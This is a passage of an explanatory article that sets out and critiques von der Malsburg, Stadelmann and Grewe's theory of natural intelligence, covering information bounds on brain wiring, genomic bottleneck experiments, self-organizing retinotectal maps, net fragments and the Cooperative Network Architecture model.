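# "A Theory of Natural Intelligence" by von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe

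## The argument from how little information builds a brain

*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* is a 17-page paper that Christoph von der Malsburg, Thilo Stadelmann and Benjamin Grewe posted online in April 2022. Since the 1970s, von der Malsburg, of the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies, has modelled how nerve connections arrange themselves. Stadelmann works on artificial intelligence at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, and Grewe works on neuroinformatics, the study of how nervous systems compute, at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. The paper bases its argument on existing literature and contains no new experiment.

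"A Theory of Natural Intelligence" argues that genes and experience together carry far too little information to specify the brain's connections one by one. It attributes the remaining structure to a third factor, emergence, in which neural activity and neural connections shape each other until they settle into stable patterns. Small patterns of this kind, which the paper calls net fragments, would explain why animals and people learn so quickly from so few examples.

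Von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe define natural intelligence as the ability of animals and humans to pursue general goals, such as feeding themselves or avoiding danger, in changing natural surroundings. Their example is a lioness stalking prey. She has to combine many factors into one strategy, and a single small disturbance can ruin the hunt.

### Describing a structure and generating it

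Describing a structure can take far more information than generating it. A structure's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

The paper illustrates this with a Julia set, a fractal with endlessly fine detail. Drawing one starts with treating each point in the plane as a complex number z and repeatedly replacing z with z² + c, where c is a fixed number. The values stay bounded for some starting points and grow without limit for others, and the Julia set is the border between the two regions. Listing that border point by point would take an infinite amount of information, yet the rule that generates it fits on one line. By contrast, the shortest program that prints a long record of coin tosses is almost always about as long as the record itself. No general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a program that produces the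 output gives only an upper limit, because a shorter one may exist.

The argument also relies on inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner that determine how it generalizes beyond its examples. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) gives the example of predicting the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but a polynomial with five free parameters can pass through all four numbers and then predict 42, or anything else. Both answers fit the data, so choosing 10 requires a prior preference for straight lines. If patterns in the world really are linear, a learner with that preference needs very few examples.

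### The genome and the wiring

The human genome has 3.3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Von der Malsburg and colleagues round this to one gigabyte.

For the wiring they assume 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and 10<sup>10</sup> neurons. Naming one neuron out of 10<sup>10</sup> takes log₂(10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 33 bits, so a list that gives an address for every synapse runs to 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is about 0.4 petabytes, which they round up to one. Without the rounding, the ratio is

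3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits ÷ 6.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits = 500,000.

The result depends little on the inputs. Zador had already done a similar calculation with ten times as many neurons, which raised the requirement only from 33 to 37 bits per synapse because the number of neurons enters through a logarithm. (Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, but the figures in his essay give a factor of about 460,000, a little under six orders.) Ignoring the order in which a neuron's 10,000 or so synapses are listed would save about 12 bits per synapse, but the gap would still be a factor of more than 300,000.

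The argument depends on the size of the brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) consider the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome of up to 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits. A table of which neuron connects to which needs only about 9 × 10<sup>4</sup> bits. The genome could hold that table about two thousand times over, so the argument doesn't show that wiring must be regular in an animal with such a small brain.

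### What experience adds

Von der Malsburg and colleagues argue that experience, like the genes, supplies too little information to specify the brain's wiring, and they give two estimates. The first is that a virtual reality program of a few gigabytes could simulate how a small child's surroundings look, because these are deliberately simple. They count the family, toys and books among these surroundings, but they don't show how they calculated the figure, and it leaves out speech because it covers only what the child sees. The second estimate is better grounded. Humans take only 1 to 2 bits per second into permanent memory, which adds up to a couple of gigabits over a long life.

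That rate comes from a 1986 paper by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes how Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music, then took sensitive tests minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material to estimate how much they remembered, then divided by the study time. The rate was about two bits per second for every kind of material. Merkle thinks the lifetime total, somewhat over 10<sup>9</sup> bits, is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

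*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much information an adult English speaker has learned about the language, from the sounds to the grammar. Its best guess is 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it word meanings, with bounds of 0.8 and 41 million. Spread over 18 years, that is nearly 2,000 bits a day, or about a fiftieth of a bit per second. Language would then take up roughly one percent of Landauer's total, which is at least compatible with his estimate. The paper also reports that two later studies of memory for individual items gave results within Landauer's range, and that Landauer replied to a detailed critique of the original estimate.

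A better-known number, 10 bits per second, measures throughput rather than storage. Throughput is, in the words of *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), how much uncertainty "a person can eliminate per second about the eventual behavioral outcome". Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, surveyed typing, speech, card memorization, video games and other tasks, and found that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A typist working at that rate may remember nothing of the manuscript. Zheng and Meister also use throughput to put a ceiling on storage. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second, never slept and lived to 100 would take in about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, just under 4 gigabytes.

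| Quantity | Bits | Wiring list is larger by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address list for all synapses | 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| Ceiling on a century of intake (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 110,000 |
| Human genome | 6.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 500,000 |
| Lifetime memory (Landauer's rate) | about 10<sup>9</sup> | 3 million |
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 260 million |

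The ceiling is open to dispute. According to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that 10 bits per second applies to deliberate cognition but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a human processes. Landauer also left out motor skill, so the estimates of experience are weakest there. But only a huge error would undermine the argument, because a person would have to retain a million bits per second, day and night, to fill the address list in a hundred years.

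Zheng and Meister put the raw sensory stream at around 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second, enough to match the wiring list in under six weeks. The case against experience therefore depends on how little of the stream leaves a lasting trace, and conscious recall might miss some of that trace. Zheng and Meister answer by citing an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw orientations within a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that restriction perfectly provides log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good answer for orientation, but natural scenes have many other statistics, some far more intricate than the spread of a single angle, and the calculation does not limit how much the brain could learn from those.

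### From a small program to a fast learner

Von der Malsburg and colleagues build the rest of their case on this gap. Laid out in order, the inference runs as follows:

1. Genes and experience, a few gigabytes in all, suffice to produce the brain.
2. The brain therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, and its wiring is highly regular.
3. The natural environment also has low Kolmogorov complexity.
4. The regularities of the brain match those of the environment.
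5. This match is the inductive bias that lets the brain learn quickly.

The starting point is right about the genes, since brains do grow from genomes of that size. Emergence explains how a short program can have a large output. But calling it a third factor next to nature and nurture can mislead, because a process that follows fixed rules adds practically no information to what it starts with. Running the Julia recipe for longer, for example, does not make the recipe longer.

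Chance, on the other hand, does add information. Whether a given nerve fibre makes a synapse on one neuron or on its neighbour depends partly on molecular noise. If chance settles just one bit per synapse, it adds 10<sup>14</sup> bits, about 15,000 times the content of the genome, and no short program could reproduce them. The full wiring of an individual brain therefore probably has a very high Kolmogorov complexity. The claim of low complexity can hold only for the wiring that matters to function, the part that would have to stay the same for the brain to work as well as it does. The paper does not distinguish this part from the rest.

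There is some evidence that the line can be drawn. Zheng and Meister point out that the human retina contains many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, spread evenly over the visual field. Neurons connect according to their type, so a change to one gene can alter the circuit in the same way at thousands of places. In simulations summarized in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) evolved only the probabilities with which cells of one type connect to cells of another. These probabilities fit in a short table and leave individual synapses to chance, yet the resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement without learning.

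Von der Malsburg and colleagues again rely on virtual reality to argue that the environment is simple, since programs of modest size can produce convincing scenes. But programmers design these scenes for human eyes and can leave out whatever people don't notice. The size of a program limits the complexity of the imitation forest it draws, while an actual forest, down to the position of each leaf, contains a great deal of accidental detail. As with the brain, the claim is more sensible if it covers only the part that matters, here the surfaces, movements and lighting an animal has to deal with. That version is plausible, but it makes the complexity of the environment depend on the animal that lives in it, so it can't be settled by looking at the environment alone.

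The argument is weakest where it claims that the brain's structure matches the world's. A salt crystal and a Julia set are both simple, but knowing one does not help predict the other. Likewise, a genome of 6.6 billion bits can take 2<sup>6,600,000,000</sup> forms, each a short program compared with the wiring list, and nearly all of them would build something useless for life on a savanna. Low complexity rules out most wirings but does not determine which of the remaining ones a brain has. Shuvaev and colleagues make a related objection from biology. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size, but rules this simple do not usually produce networks that can compute anything complex, and repeated modules cannot hold knowledge as specific as a spider's ability to build a web.

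So the match between the brain's wiring and the world needs separate evidence, and there is some for vision. The statistics of a natural image are about the same in the bottom left corner as in the top right, and the retina has the same symmetry because its cell types repeat across the visual field. Zheng and Meister note that this design was copied in convolutional networks, the image recognition systems that reuse one small set of weights at every position. Here the wiring matches a regularity in the world, which reduces how much there is to learn. This does not show where the match came from, or that it extends to food, danger and other animals.

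Von der Malsburg and colleagues offer a hypothesis, not a demonstration, that the match makes learning fast. They argue that the brain learns efficiently and that a system that learns efficiently needs a strong bias towards its domain, so they "feel encouraged to propose the hypothesis" that self-organized wiring, together with the dynamics of its activity, is that bias. This is an inference to an explanation, and other explanations compete with it. Zheng and Meister consider a similar gap, between the 50 terabytes that synaptic strengths could hold and the roughly 5 gigabytes that a person ever needs to store. They interpret the gap as spare capacity that allows the brain to store things in redundant and inefficient ways. Redundant wiring also has low complexity, but it need not resemble anything outside the brain.

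### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Zador starts from the same mismatch but concludes that the bias fits the world because animals with badly fitting biases left fewer descendants. Since the genome cannot list connections, it has to encode rules for making them, and any information about the world accumulated through evolution must pass through this "genomic bottleneck" in every generation. Selection over hundreds of millions of years has kept the rules that produce useful circuits.

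Zador's evidence is innate behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Rat pups form a neural map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, although its contents depend on where they are. Zador also suspects that a small genome is an advantage, because a tight limit favours generic rules over narrow ones, much as a penalty on complexity keeps a statistical model from fitting noise. Genomes can grow larger, and one lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of the human genome.

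Von der Malsburg and colleagues credit evolution with the basic drives and behaviours, and with the coarse initial wiring from which self-organization begins. They disagree with Zador about the source of the finer structure that makes perception and learning possible. They attribute it to the wiring patterns that can stabilize themselves, whereas Zador attributes it to the rules that survived selection.

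Shuvaev and colleagues, with Zador among them, turned the bottleneck into an experiment. A small "genomic" network takes binary tags for two neurons as input, and its output is the strength of the connection between them. Applied to every pair, it fills in all the weights of a much larger network. The aim is to minimize

E₀(G) + λH(G),

where E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genomic network G, and λ sets the trade-off between them. In practice Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the size and reduced the error in rounds. They trained the large network on its task for a few steps, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and started again.

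On handwritten digits, a genomic network 322 times smaller than the network it generated gave 94% accuracy before training, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% after full training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76% before training, compared with 89% after full training. So a network can be highly compressible and still perform a task well, as the 2022 argument requires. The largest compression that kept performance nearly intact was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, which is still far from 500,000-fold.

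*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports mixed results on learning speed. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started at a higher level but improved at the same rate as networks starting from scratch. Compressing a network trained on digits slightly slowed its later learning of clothing images. When the new task was reading house numbers, a network that received only its first layer through the bottleneck reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for one that received an ordinary copy of that layer, but transferring the last two layers did harm. A simulated cheetah adapted faster to stronger gravity if its network had come through the bottleneck, because it had learned to run normally instead of sliding along on its chin. Compression can evidently produce a bias that speeds up learning, but only when the source task is rich enough and the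 new task shares its structure.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back on itself. On two tasks, a small generating network produced weights that worked as well as those from direct training and were far more compressible. These experiments favour Zador's account over a general appeal to regularity, because the small network acquired the useful structure through training on a task, a role Zador assigns to evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues did not test the rival account, because the small network in their model sets the connections directly, without a stage in which spontaneous activity organises them.

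## How net fragments form and represent the world

Von der Malsburg and colleagues call the loop between neural activity and connections network self-organization. Their model case is the map from the eye to the brain. In vertebrates, nerve fibres from the retina grow to the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, and arrive in more or less random order. They soon rearrange themselves so that neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the tectum.

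### The loop, step by step

Von der Malsburg (2021), in *Toward understanding the neural code of the brain*, describes a version of the process driven by electrical activity:

1. Chemical gradients guide the fibres to the tectum, where they form a first, diffuse map.
2. Neurons in the retina fire spontaneously. Short-range connections between them make neighbours fire together in local clusters.
3. The fibres carry this activity to the tectum, where short-range connections again produce local clusters.
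4. Connections between a retinal cluster and the tectal cluster it sets off grow stronger. This is Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of connections between neurons that fire together.
5. Each gain comes at the expense of other connections that leave the same retinal neuron or reach the same tectal neuron.
6. New clusters form under the changed wiring, and the cycle repeats until the wiring no longer changes.

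The loop creates order because a single connection is too weak to make a neuron fire. Several signals have to arrive together, and they normally do so only if they have a common source. For example, two neighbouring retinal neurons, a and a′, might connect to two neighbouring tectal neurons, b and b′ respectively. A signal can then get from a to b′ through b (a → b → b′) or through a′ (a → a′ → b′). Both routes have two steps, so the signals arrive at about the same time and together help to fire b′, which strengthens the connections along both routes. If a′ connected to a distant part of the tectum instead, its signals would arrive without this support, and competition would gradually remove the connection. According to von der Malsburg (2018), in *Concerning the Neuronal Code*, the result is a network with few connections per neuron and many small loops like the one these two routes form.

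Order can also arise in patches that do not fit together. This is less likely when clusters start large and connections start diffuse, and both then shrink, because the coarse layout settles before the detail.

### Evidence from the eye-to-brain map

Von der Malsburg and colleagues write that of the mechanisms proposed for this map, "only one survived comparison to experiment", namely network self-organization. That is too strong if it means electrical activity alone forms the map. A year earlier, von der Malsburg had reported that experiments showed a role for both activity and marker molecules. But he also counts some chemical mechanisms as self-organization. In a model he developed with David Willshaw in the 1970s, incoming fibres change the chemical labels in the tectum, and the labels guide the fibres.

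The idea of chemical labels goes back to Roger Sperry, and *Sperry versus Hebb* contrasts it with the activity-based tradition. In mice, retinal neurons carry receptors called EphA in amounts that increase from the nose side of the retina to the temple side. The superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the tectum, carries matching molecules called ephrin-As, which increase from front to back and mostly repel fibres with EphA. Fibres from the temple side therefore end at the front. Disrupting these signals makes fibres end in the wrong places along the front-to-back axis, according to the review *The Mouse Superior Colliculus*.

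Ephrins apparently guide fibres to roughly the right place, while correlated firing keeps neighbours together. *Different roles of axon guidance cues and patterned spontaneous activity* compares mice that lack ephrin-As with mice whose retinas produce abnormal waves of spontaneous firing. In both groups, neurons in the colliculus responded to an unusually large part of the visual field. In the mice without ephrin-As, the regions where a neuron responded to light switching on and to light switching off still overlapped, which suggests that neighbouring retinal cells still reached the same target. This overlap broke down in the mice with abnormal waves.

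*Hebbian instruction of axonal connectivity by endogenous correlated spontaneous activity* (Matsumoto, Barson and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence for the Hebbian step. The team watched individual fibres in newborn mice for hours while recording the retinal waves. They could predict whether a branch would appear, stay or vanish from how closely its activity matched that of neighbouring fibres or target neurons. When they made the activity of single fibres out of sync with their surroundings, the fibres branched differently.

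No model yet combines these influences correctly. Hjorth, Sterratt and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative assessment of computational models for retinotopic map formation*, tested four models against data from normal mice and four kinds of mutant, and none accounted for all the data. Willshaw was one of the researchers, and one of the models descended from his work with von der Malsburg. In one mutant, about 40 percent of the retinal cells carry extra EphA, at levels that have no counterpart in the colliculus, yet the whole retina still connects to it. This rules out models in which every fibre has a fixed chemical address. In another mutant, which lacks three ephrin-As, the map keeps some overall order. Even the two models that included neural activity could reproduce this order only after the researchers put back a weak chemical gradient. The study left out mice with altered retinal activity,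 so it can't show how much activity contributes.

Zebrafish provide a more serious challenge. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (2024), Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert kept larvae from 36 hours after fertilization until the sixth day in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses. Once free of the drug, the fish turned with a moving striped pattern 75 to 90 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for normally raised fish. They swam at most half as often as normal, but their neurons already had the usual preferences for direction of motion.

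This is compatible with the 2022 paper, in which genes control the circuits an animal needs at birth. An animal also doesn't need a precise map to follow a pattern that fills its whole visual field. But the experiment shows that well-ordered wiring alone isn't evidence that neural activity arranged it. A chemical version of the loop could have run while the neurons were silent, but if self-organization is defined that broadly, it is hard to think of an experiment that would count against it.

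### From the map to the cortex

There is much less evidence for the extension to the cerebral cortex. In the cortex, the loop would produce net fragments, small sets of neurons whose learned connections support one another's firing. Von der Malsburg (2023), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*, starts from random connections between nearby cortical neurons. Input from the eyes repeatedly activates some of these neurons together, and connections grow between them. Neurons that get support from their neighbours then respond more strongly than the rest, which reinforces the group. Whole images never repeat exactly, so only small groups recur often enough to become fragments. A neuron can belong to several fragments, and its connections in one do not compete with those in another.

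Similar groups of neurons can form without input from the eyes. *Emergence of spontaneous assembly activity in developing neural networks without afferent input* reanalyses recordings from zebrafish that had lost both eyes 24 hours after fertilization. Sets of neurons in the tectum still fired together in recurring patterns, much as in normal fish. But firing together does not prove that the neurons have the interlocking connections of a net fragment. A wiring diagram could test this better. In *A Vision Architecture* (2014), von der Malsburg predicts that the cortex is full of "diamond motifs", short alternative pathways that leave one neuron and meet again at another.

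### How a net becomes active

A net is a larger active network made of overlapping fragments. Von der Malsburg assumes that a cortical neuron has about 10<sup>4</sup> excitatory inputs and that one neuron in 10<sup>4</sup> is active in a net. With random wiring, the average number of active inputs per neuron would be

10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 1.

A neuron needs a few dozen active inputs to fire. If the inputs were independent, the chance of at least 24 being active at once would be about 6 × 10<sup>−25</sup>, so it would practically never happen in a brain of 10<sup>10</sup> neurons. Von der Malsburg also cites a lower requirement of 10 inputs if they arrive at precisely the same time. Even then, only about 1,100 neurons would have enough active inputs by chance, when a million should be active. Nets therefore require specially formed wiring.

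Input briefly excites between 0.1% and 1% of neurons. A wave of inhibition then silences every neuron that lacks enough support from other excited neurons, and the neurons that remain active form the net.

At the upper end of that range, where one neuron in 100 is active, random connections alone give each neuron 100 active inputs, so a fixed requirement of a few dozen would silence almost no neurons. At one in 1,000, random connections supply only 10, and neurons with the right connections can stand out. So either the first burst has to stay small or inhibition has to grow with total activity. The balancing inhibition that von der Malsburg tentatively suggests might grow in this way.

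The visual cortex, at least, has many neurons to select from. Von der Malsburg cites estimates of 140 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and about a million fibres leaving each retina. He proposes that many neurons respond to the same small feature, such as an edge, but have different connections to their surroundings. The edge would at first excite all of these neurons, and inhibition would then leave active only those whose connections fit the rest of the picture. If each fragment used 50 of a neuron's 10,000 inputs, the neuron could belong to 200 fragments without using any connection twice.

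Von der Malsburg and colleagues argue that perception is fast because net fragments are selected everywhere at once. Ambiguous input excites many incompatible fragments, and the combination that fits together best suppresses the others. They compare this process to magnetization, in which atoms line up collectively without a search through the possible arrangements.

### From texture to whole objects

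Neurons in primary visual cortex respond to simple patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle, in a small part of the visual field. A patch of fur or bark activates a characteristic group of these neurons. Within some months of early experience, a net fragment would form for each of the most common patches. Von der Malsburg and colleagues liken these fragments to the codebook of an image compression program, which replaces each block of a picture with an entry from a fixed list.

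Neighbouring fragments share neurons and connections, and each can stay active only if it fits the ones around it. The surface of an object therefore activates one continuous net, which also helps separate the object from its background. That net may never occur again, although all its fragments are familiar.

In most artificial networks for image recognition, by contrast, a single unit high in a hierarchy represents a complex feature and responds whenever its own inputs match. Von der Malsburg illustrates the difference with a picture of a scene that also forms a large face, with a sitting person as the nose. Detectors that use only local information would identify the person, while a net for the face supports only the local details that fit a nose.

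### Recognizing an object in any position

Every eye movement shifts the image of an object to different neurons in primary visual cortex. A representation of the object that stays the same through these shifts presumably lies in inferotemporal cortex, a higher visual area. Von der Malsburg and colleagues propose that the two areas are connected by a homeomorphic mapping, which links two nets one-to-one, joining neurons of the same type and keeping neighbours next to each other. When the image moves, the brain would switch to a different mapping and keep the net in inferotemporal cortex unchanged. Charles Anderson and David Van Essen proposed switchable connections of this kind in 1987 and called them shifter circuits.

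A complete mapping for every position, size and angle would take far too many control signals. The brain could instead assemble mappings from maplets, small bundles of fibres that each connect a patch in the lower area to a patch in the higher one. A control unit switches each maplet on or off. In the version von der Malsburg describes, a control unit becomes more active the more closely the signals on its fibres resemble the activity of their target neurons. Control units excite each other if their maplets form a smooth map and inhibit each other if their maplets send different patches to the same place, so a consistent mapping can switch on as a whole.

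The mappings do not depend on the object, so one exposure to a new object should be enough to learn it. A child who already has the mappings only needs to store one net for a new toy. All the mappings then work for the toy, including those for positions and sizes in which the child has never seen it. Von der Malsburg and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognized new objects in a changed position and pose after one brief look.

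The argument is convincing for shifts and changes of size, but less so for rotation in depth. When an object turns far enough, new surfaces come into view that a mapping cannot link to anything the child has stored. Von der Malsburg wrote in 2018 that models of an object's intrinsic shape develop after inspection from many angles.

### What the face models showed

In 1996 Laurenz Wiskott and von der Malsburg built a model that recognized faces by letting a mapping between a photograph and each stored face organize itself from scratch. Von der Malsburg later estimated that real neurons would take 10 to 100 seconds to recognize a face this way.

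Control units solved the speed problem. Wolfrum's doctoral thesis, *Information Routing, Correspondence Finding, and Object Recognition in the Brain* (2008), describes a model with an input grid of 400 points and a face template of 48 landmarks, such as points on the eyes and chin. Each grid point had one control unit for each landmark, 19,200 in all. With the time constants Wolfrum chose, the network settled in about 80 milliseconds. The model stored one photograph of each of 1,196 people and had to identify them in new photographs. The table compares its accuracy with that of 13 systems in an official evaluation.

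| New photographs | Wolfrum's model | Best of the 13 systems | Average of the 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same day, different expression | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| One day to 18 months later | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| More than 18 months later | 26% | 52% | 22% |

Wolfrum's model could recognize a face from a single example, at least in photographs taken on the same day. But Wolfrum supplied the feature detectors, the landmarks and the stored faces, so the model did not have to learn what a face is. It could handle changes in position but not in size or orientation. Von der Malsburg points to a separate 2015 simulation in which the wiring of the control units organized itself.

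Many other models of vision use pooling, in which one unit responds to a feature anywhere within a region. Pooling is fast and good at sorting pictures into categories, but it discards information about how the parts fit together, so it may classify a scrambled face as a real one. People can tell in under 150 milliseconds whether a picture contains an animal, which many researchers take as evidence for a single quick pass of this kind. Wolfrum thinks the brain probably uses both pooling and mappings, with mappings used when the input is new or ambiguous.

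### John loves Mary

Von der Malsburg also intends nets to answer an objection that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised in 1988. They argued that a set of active neurons cannot represent a structured thought. Suppose one neuron represents John, another Mary and a third loving. The same three neurons are active for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

Separate neurons for each person as the one who acts and as the one acted upon would distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". But they can't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", because both activate the same set of neurons. They also make it hard to generalize, since John who loves and John who is loved share no neurons. Giving each sentence its own neuron removes the ambiguity, but 1,000 names and 1,000 verbs would already require a billion neurons.

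This is an instance of the binding problem, the question of how a brain or network represents which features belong together. Von der Malsburg raised it in a 1981 report, *The correlation theory of brain function*, and proposed that neurons representing parts of the same thing fire in synchrony, and that the connections between them change rapidly to match. In 1986 he and Werner Schneider used the idea in a model that separated several simulated voices speaking at once. Early recordings from animals looked promising, but in 1999 critics challenged supporters to demonstrate synchrony across all the neurons responding to an object. According to von der Malsburg, nobody ever did, and much of the field lost interest in both the binding problem and his solution.

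In the face models, meanwhile, the emphasis shifted from timing to connections. Synchrony still helped form the mapping in 1996, but by 2008 the active connections alone determined what belonged with what. In 2018 von der Malsburg made this a general principle, arguing that a brain state consists of the active neurons and the active connections between them. Connections can switch on and off as quickly as neurons, but only in arrangements that self-organization has already formed. He called this a "radical deviation from current convictions".

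"John loves Mary" would be a single net, in which the neurons for John are linked to those for the subject of a sentence and the neurons for Mary to those for the object. "Mary loves John" would have the same neurons but different links. The neurons for each name would include neurons for many finer features, such as being a person, so the sentence would share part of its structure with "Bill hates Sally". Von der Malsburg regards such shared structure as the basis for understanding and producing new sentences.

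That does remove the ambiguity, but von der Malsburg offers it as a claim and does not simulate even one sentence. A new sentence can only use connections that already exist, so every name a person knows must already be able to link to every role. He relies on fragments learned in earlier contexts to provide these connections, but does not estimate how many fragments a speaker would need.

### Schemata and goals

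A schema is an abstract pattern that concrete cases can fit, such as the general form of a face or a goal-directed behaviour. Von der Malsburg and colleagues suggest that a homeomorphic mapping could link a schema to a case just as it links a stored object to an image. They present this as conjecture, calling the idea "tempting" and the mechanism "conceivable".

A lioness's schema for stalking might include prey, cover and a line of approach. A mapping would connect these to a particular antelope, a patch of tall grass and a route between them. The lioness would use the schema to pick out the relevant parts of the scene, and could learn from the outcome by changing a few connections. The 2022 paper proposes that schemas and mappings like these connect general goals with particular situations.

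Faces are an easy case. The image and the template are both two-dimensional sheets, so matching one point narrows down where its neighbours can go. A hunt has no such fixed layout. The brain would have to find a part of the net for the whole situation that matches the schema neuron for neuron and connection for connection. Von der Malsburg acknowledges that this problem is intractable for networks in general, though efficient solutions exist for some kinds, including networks whose elements carry labels. He has not shown that the problem can be solved efficiently for the nets that represent goals and situations, and he reports a working demonstration only for the face schema.

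## A computer model of net fragments

The Cooperative Network Architecture (CNA) is a computer model of nets and net fragments. Pascal Sager of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) built it with Jan Deriu, Stadelmann, Grewe and von der Malsburg. They posted a first version in 2024, and *Neural Computation* published it in 2026, according to Sager's ZHAW staff page.

The model covers a single visual area. It has no higher area that stores objects and no homeomorphic mappings, so it can test only the first part of the theory, which is that experience produces net fragments and that fragments learned from simple patterns combine into nets for new patterns.

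### How the model processes an image

Sager, Grewe and colleagues (2025), in *The Cooperative Network Architecture*, start from an image of 32 by 32 black or white pixels. The model processes it in these steps:

1. Four fixed filters look for short line segments at every location: vertical, horizontal and the two diagonals. Each filter covers 5 by 5 pixels and outputs 1 if it finds its segment and 0 if it doesn't. A line at 20 degrees activates both the horizontal filter and one of the diagonal ones.
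2. A second stage has ten neurons for each filter at each location, or 40,960 in all. Each neuron adds up its support, which is the total weight of its connections from active filters and from second-stage neurons that were active one step earlier. Connections reach up to five pixels in every direction.
3. Among the ten neurons for the same filter and location, the one with the most support wins, and the other nine switch off.
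4. The model divides each neuron's support by the largest support for the same feature anywhere in the image. The result, s, lies between 0 and 1.
5. The model raises s to the power γ = 1.2 + 0.2t, where t is the number of the step, starting from 0. The neuron is active if the result exceeds a threshold.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat with the new set of active neurons.

The requirement gets stricter with time because a number between 0 and 1 shrinks as its exponent grows. With a threshold of 0.7, a neuron needs 74 percent of the largest support at t = 0 and 80 percent at t = 2. Each neuron that drops out stops supporting its neighbours, so a poorly connected group can collapse in a chain reaction.

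This is a workable version of the inhibition that von der Malsburg had left vague. Because support counts only relative to the best-supported neuron, a large first burst of activity does not push every neuron past the threshold. By these equations, though, even an image of pure noise would leave at least one neuron active, because the best-supported neuron always has s = 1, and 1 to any power is 1.

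The ten alternative neurons in step 3 implement von der Malsburg's idea of giving each small feature many neurons with different connections. A short horizontal segment can belong to a level line or to a slightly tilted one. If a single neuron represented the segment in both cases, its connections would average over the two and fit neither well. With ten neurons, each can specialize in some of the contexts.

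### Fragments and nets as sets

Sager and colleagues define a net fragment from the viewpoint of one neuron. The fragment of neuron i contains i itself and every neuron that is currently supporting it:

F(i) = {i} ∪ {j : w(j→i) > 0 and j was active one step earlier}

Here w(j→i) is the weight of the connection from j to i. This definition counts j as a member even if i does not support it, so it is looser than the description in the 2022 paper, in which the neurons of a fragment support one another. Sager and colleagues expect the connections to become nearly symmetric anyway as activity settles.

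A net is what results from following these links as far as they go. Starting from an active neuron i,

N<sub>1</sub>(i) = F(i)

N<sub>r</sub>(i) = N<sub>r−1</sub>(i) together with F(j) for every active j in N<sub>r−1</sub>(i)

and the net is the union of all the N<sub>r</sub>(i), known as the closure. The training lines are 28 pixels long, for example, and connections reach five pixels. If neighbouring neurons along the line all support each other, a net that starts in the middle covers the whole line in three rounds.

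The definition sets no minimum weight, so one weak connection is enough to merge two nets. This is useful for the walls and roof of a house, which should form one net, but two objects that overlap in a picture would also merge. Separating such objects is a large part of the binding problem, but the test images don't test this because each contains only one figure.

### Learning from 59 lines

Before training, the second stage is a copy of the first. Each neuron has a connection of weight 1 from its own filter and another to itself, and all other weights are 0. After each image, a Hebbian rule updates every weight:

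w ← min(max(w + 0.2ρ, 0), 1)

ρ is the average correlation between the activity of the two connected neurons. The weight rises if they tend to fire together and falls if they tend to fire separately. Weights stay between 0 and 1, so connections can only support a neuron's activity, and all suppression comes from the competition and the threshold.

Every location uses the same weights, as in other convolutional networks, and ρ is an average over the whole image, so a fragment learned in one place is available everywhere. This makes learning much easier, but the programmers have supplied a regularity that self-organization is supposed to produce in the brain.

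The training images show straight lines through the centre, at 59 different angles. The model processes 300 images in each of 100 training cycles, for a total of 30,000 images, or about 500 per line. Von der Malsburg and colleagues proposed net fragments to explain learning from few examples, but Sager and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of images the model needs.

### New shapes

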